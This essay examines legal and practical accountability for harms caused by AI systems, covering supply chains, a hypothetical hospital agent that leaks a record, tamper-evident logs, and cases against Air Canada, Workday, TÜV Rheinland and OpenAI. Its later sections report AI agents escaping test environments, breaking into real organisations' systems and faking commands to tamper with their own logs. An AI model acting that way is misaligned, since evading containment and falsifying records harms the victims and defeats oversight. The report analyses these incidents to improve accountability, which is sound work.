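Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, explained why often nobody answers for harm caused by software. When many people contribute to a harmful result, it may be impossible to find one whose conduct was bad enough to explain it. She called this the problem of many hands, a term from political theory. She described three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

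Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safety devices used in earlier models, and the machine's error messages were so frequent and obscure that operators learned to override them. She wanted clear standards of care for people who write software, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defective consumer software. She also warned against letting compensation end the search for whoever did wrong.

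In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) extended the problem to AI services that several companies supply together. If everyone involved works for one company, its director can order them to produce their documents. Nobody has that power over the hospital, the vendor and the laboratory together. Each company also sees only part of the chain, and Cobbe and her co-authors call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". The hospital knows its vendor but may not know which company's servers run the model, or in which country. Vadlamani and colleagues likewise observe that no single actor can see everything about a complex AI system, because even the developer's teams can miss behaviour that users notice later.

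### Five ways to leak a record

A woman and her former husband once shared a telephone number. He messages an AI agent from that number to ask about "our next appointment", and the agent tells him. At least five faults could explain why it does.

| Fault | What went wrong | Evidence | Who holds it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nobody specified how callers must prove their identity, so the agent relies on the telephone number | The specification, its drafts and messages about it | Hospital and vendor | The hospital, and the vendor if it noticed the gap and kept quiet |
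| Defective build | The specification required a password, but the software skips it for shared numbers | Code, bug reports, a log of record lookups | Vendor, and the laboratory for the model | The vendor, and the laboratory if its model fell short of what it promised |
| Careless deployment | The hospital switched off the password check during a busy week | The history of settings, staff messages | Hospital | The hospital |
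| Inadequate check | The auditor never tested a shared number | The audit contract, test plan, transcripts and report | Auditor, with some copies at the hospital | The auditor, for the quality of its check |
| User's instruction | A receptionist told the agent to send the man the details | The conversation, the account that gave the instruction, training records | Hospital | The receptionist to her employer, and the hospital to the patient |

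The agent breached R1 in all five cases, because it disclosed one patient's record to another person. The message to the man therefore proves the breach but does not show who caused it, and the patient has almost none of the evidence needed to establish that.

A defective build needs the most technical investigation, since the fault may lie in the vendor's software or the laboratory's model. An investigator should first look at what the model received. If the vendor's software gave the model the woman's record before checking who was asking, the vendor created the risk, even if a better model would not have disclosed the record. The laboratory may also have to explain itself if it advertised that the model follows privacy instructions 99.9% of the time, but the model follows them in only 950 of 1,000 reruns of the conversation. It can explain the difference only if it has kept the version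 that was running on the day of the incident.

The auditor did not leak anything, so a poor audit does not excuse the vendor. To hold the auditor partly responsible for the leak, the woman would have to show that a competent check would have found the fault and that the hospital would then have fixed it in time. If the contract excluded shared numbers from the audit, whoever insisted on that exclusion should answer for the gap.

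The receptionist's name in the log is not enough reason to blame her. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that the system's design produced. It also cites a 2010 review which found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated outputs. A record of approval also doesn't show whether the person had any practical chance to refuse. Under R4a, for example, a named doctor can approve changes to patients' appointments. If she approves 180 of them in 15 minutes, she has five seconds for each, and the hospital should answer for giving her an impossible job. The log should therefore record how long reviewers took and how often they refused.

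Two faults can also occur together. Suppose the software skips the password check and the receptionist also tells the agent to send the details. Either fault alone would have caused the leak. If a lawyer asks whether the leak would have happened without one party's fault, the answer is yes for each party, so both seem to escape blame although both did something wrong. It is better to ask whether each party did what it was supposed to do.

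The patient should not have to work out how responsibility is divided before she is compensated. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, organisations that share responsibility for unlawful processing can each be liable for the whole of the damage. She could claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover the vendor's share. That leaves the hospital and the vendor, which have the evidence, to argue over how to split the compensation.

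### What logs and identifiers add

An investigator can tell the five faults apart only with a log that includes each message, the model version, the prompt, the settings, the records the agent opened and the account each instruction came from. A log of the conversation alone would not show that somebody had switched off the password check.

The vendor keeps this log and may want to change it after a leak. A chain of fingerprints makes changes visible. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

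hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which laboratories can also use to commit to a set of weights. Suppose the vendor sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every night. If the vendor deletes a March entry in June, every later fingerprint changes and no longer matches the auditor's copies. The method can't reveal an event that nobody logged. An agent with broad access might also tamper with its own log, as the agents in the Hugging Face investigation did by faking commands. The hospital's database should therefore keep a separate list, which the agent cannot edit, of who opened each record.

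Someone must also keep the logs long enough. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the booking agent is probably not a high-risk system. A patient may not discover a leak until two years later. Keeping logs longer would help her prove the leak, but it would also leave more private conversations for someone to steal. The hospital could therefore keep the list of record lookups for longer than the full text of conversations.

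When an agent deals with unfamiliar parties, an identifier can show them which agent is acting and who deployed it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. Suppose a patient's AI assistant asks a hospital's agent for her test results. The hospital needs to know which company runs the assistant and whether the patient authorised it. A cryptographic signature would stop another program from simply copying the identifier, but it would not prove that the patient had agreed to this particular request. An agent that has escaped its operator's control may not show an identifier, so anyone it harms would need network records to find out where it came from.

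Customers can ask for third-party test results before something goes wrong, but these results are rarely public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no information on third-party testing for 23 of them, and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't check what an unpublished test left out or whether the developer fixed the problems it revealed.

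### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal observed that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was part of the airline's website.

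The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot's information was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so he did not need the chatbot's code or training data. This fits Singh's view that a message can bind whoever sends it, regardless of what the program "believed".

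The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies well to the hospital, which chose to answer patients through an agent and can't expect them to investigate its suppliers. Air Canada could still have sought the money from whoever built the chatbot, if their contract allowed it. Moffatt's case was unusually easy because he knew what the chatbot had told him and how much it had cost him. A job applicant ranked too low by a hiring tool may not even know the tool exists.

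### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which led him to suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. He sued Workday in 2023.

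American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. Mobley argues that employers handed Workday part of their job of choosing candidates. He does not claim that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the agent argument to go forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

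In June 2026, Lin also let most of the claims under California law proceed, including claims by people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the applicants had revised their complaint to say that the screening came from Workday's operations in California. This matters for AI supply chains because a vendor could otherwise argue that it is answerable only where each of its customers is located.

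The current dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for everybody whether it discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject this. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions.
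- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up.
- Recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.
- More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

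These are Workday's claims, and the court has not ruled on them. It will hold a hearing on 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. If 200 people apply for one job, 199 are turned down with or without the software. A feature could halve older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, and nearly all would still report rejection or silence. A better test would be whether the gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants was wider at employers that used the feature, but according to Workday, the data the applicants obtained does not include age.

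Workday's objection to group treatment is stronger. If a customer never switched on the features, they can't have harmed its applicants, and different settings may produce different results. But Workday and its customers are much better placed than the applicants to know who was scored, and if the applicants have to sue individually, few will be able to afford the investigation. Montgomery notes a wider pattern in which companies attribute decisions to something or someone else. Air Canada blamed the software, and Workday points to human decisions.

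Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias. An outside audit of each feature, with results by age, race and disability, would give the court much better evidence than either side's description of the software. The audit would have to cover the settings customers use.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for certain kinds of damage caused by a defect, even without negligence. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so someone harmed by an agent might have a claim against both the agent's vendor and the laboratory that built the underlying model.

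The directive would probably not help the woman whose appointment the agent disclosed. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover privacy breaches or discrimination on their own, so R1 and R3 depend mainly on other laws. It would cover a patient whose cancer spread because faulty software had postponed her scan.

She would normally have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

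1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
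3. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence. These rules directly address the problem of many hands, because a company that withholds its records is more likely to be held liable. If the vendor has a log showing that its software worked properly and a clerk postponed the scan by mistake, it has a strong reason to keep that log and produce it. A company with no logs may struggle to rebut the presumptions.

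An audit report can help either side. If the auditor warned the vendor about lost appointments, the patient can ask the court for the report. If the auditor tested postponements thoroughly and found no fault, the vendor can use the report in its defence, though a certificate alone does not end the case. The directive does not list auditors among the businesses liable for defects, so a claim against the auditor needs another legal basis.

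### When the checker is liable

The most important case about a certifier's liability involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and assessed its quality system. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went out of business, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

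TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It did not examine the implants or the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. TÜV Rheinland answered that it had done what the rules required and that PIP had deceived it too.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to find out. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body that fails in this duty must compensate patients. Schmitt lost her case in Germany because the courts found no such evidence, but Germany's highest civil court held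 in another PIP case in 2020 that patients can in principle sue a notified body. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

These rulings suggest when the hospital's auditor should be liable. If the auditor honestly reports that it tested 3,000 calls and none came from a shared number, it should not be liable for a leak that only such a call could cause. It should be liable if it claims to have tested shared numbers when it hasn't, or if a receptionist told it about an earlier leak and it passed the agent without investigating. A certifier that checked only the paperwork should say so prominently on its certificate, since a patient would reasonably assume that someone had looked at the product.

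Under unlimited liability, an auditor's expected loss could exceed its fee. If an auditor charges $500,000 and has a 1% chance of facing a claim for $100 million, its expected loss is $1 million. It would have to charge far more, buy insurance or refuse the work, and small non-profits might be the first to leave. Complete immunity would give auditors too little reason to be careful. A cap on liability, tied to compulsory insurance, is a reasonable compromise if it does not protect auditors that lie. The EU AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

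Europe has also changed inspections through its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. These visits probably do more for patients than a lawsuit after a fraud.

### When a test does the damage

A check can also cause harm. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems while being tested. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. In a report linked from *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ITPro attributed misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, a company that tests AI models.

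That report identifies where the misconfigurations came from but doesn't settle who should answer for the damage. Suppose a contractor builds an imitation company for a model to attack and accidentally leaves a route to the internet. The contractor should answer for that mistake. But the developer chose to run a model that can break into computers. It could have confirmed that the environment was closed before the test started, watched the traffic, and stopped the test when the model reached a real address. If the contract made the contractor responsible for checking that the environment was closed and the developer responsible for watching the traffic, each may have assumed that the other's safeguard would be enough.

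An investigator would need the contractor's configuration files, the developer's instructions and monitoring records, and the victim's network logs. The victim has only its own logs and may not realise the attack came from a test. A test operator could register its network addresses with an independent body so that a company under attack could find out whom to call. If several laboratories use the same contractor, one faulty template can affect them all.

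OpenAI's systems also reached Australian government sites, and one reported incident involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The people whose interests were at stake had no contract with OpenAI, and the main lawsuit about its conduct is in the United States.

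### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. No court has ruled on these allegations.

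The state makes two legal claims. One is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up related profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. There are two named defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to:

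80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The state may count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to the company.

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, though not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

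OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint about unequal enforcement may be fair, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

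Some of the most useful evidence about the care OpenAI took comes from its disclosures, which Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has arranged chronologically. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. When OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service, it also wiped the agents' message board, which held some of the evidence.

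A decision on 27 June to continue the tests can look worse after the attack than it did at the time. To judge it fairly, a court would need to know what the staff had seen and who had the authority to stop them. States can demand records of this, which other outsiders can only request. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which several states told OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents and protect employees who report wrongdoing. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

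OpenAI also has an internal forum, a safety committee of its non-profit parent. OpenAI's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware give the committee the power to delay or stop model releases, and its chair has testified that it formally requested two delays. But in September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, or that anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. All but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee, which may make it hard for the committee to judge the company's conduct.

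What a company has to answer for also depends on the rules that the forum applies. A company can reduce what it answers for by making a weaker promise in the document that the law enforces. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits it to work with third parties on evaluations. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain notes that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document.

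### Whether outside checks spread the blame

Critics of audits argue that every extra checker gives the others another person to blame. The vendor can say it relied on the certificate, and the auditor can reply that it tested only what the contract specified. The hospital's staff may watch the agent less closely because they think someone else has checked it. The PIP case shows that this fear is realistic. A certificate helped the company sell its implants, and courts were still arguing over the certifier's duties more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

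Supporters reply that without an outside check, there is often no record to argue about. Before METR and its colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, the public had only the accounts of the two companies involved. The investigators' figure of about 700 participating agents now appears in reports of California's complaint. A regulator, a journalist or an injured company can compare OpenAI's statements with the investigators' findings.

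Both effects are real, and the law can influence which is stronger. If a certificate reduces the developer's liability, each new checker takes some responsibility away from someone else. If the hospital, the vendor and the laboratory all keep their full duties, adding an auditor means one more party is accountable. The GDPR takes the second approach by allowing several organisations to each be held liable for the full compensation. The hospital's patients should not have to find out who built its AI system, just as Moffatt did not have to find out who built Air Canada's chatbot.

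The quality of the record also matters. TÜV Rheinland's eight announced inspections did not expose the fraud, so they mainly gave PIP documents to show its customers. An audit report is much more useful to a court if it states what the auditor tested, what it asked to see and what the company refused. The 80 incidents are a reason not to expect too much of voluntary checks, because by California's account OpenAI reported more failures to the state than outside researchers had found. Researchers can produce evidence, but some of it will come out only when a forum can demand answers.

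A harder objection is that lawsuits discourage disclosure. OpenAI published embarrassing details about its incidents, and California cites such disclosures against it. Another company's lawyers may conclude that it should investigate less, write less down and invite no outside investigators. American aviation law offers a partial solution. People suing for damages after a crash can't use the official report on the probable cause as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect the conclusions of a candid safety investigation while leaving logs, settings and internal warnings available to courts. It should not protect a company that hides evidence from the investigators.

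The hospital can do some of this by contract before it launches the agent. It can accept responsibility to patients itself, whichever supplier is at fault. It can also require the vendor and the auditor to keep their records for as long as a patient can sue, and the vendor to get the same commitment from the laboratory. The laboratory may refuse, since one hospital is a small customer. The hospital would then know before the first leak that it could not count on getting the laboratory's records.
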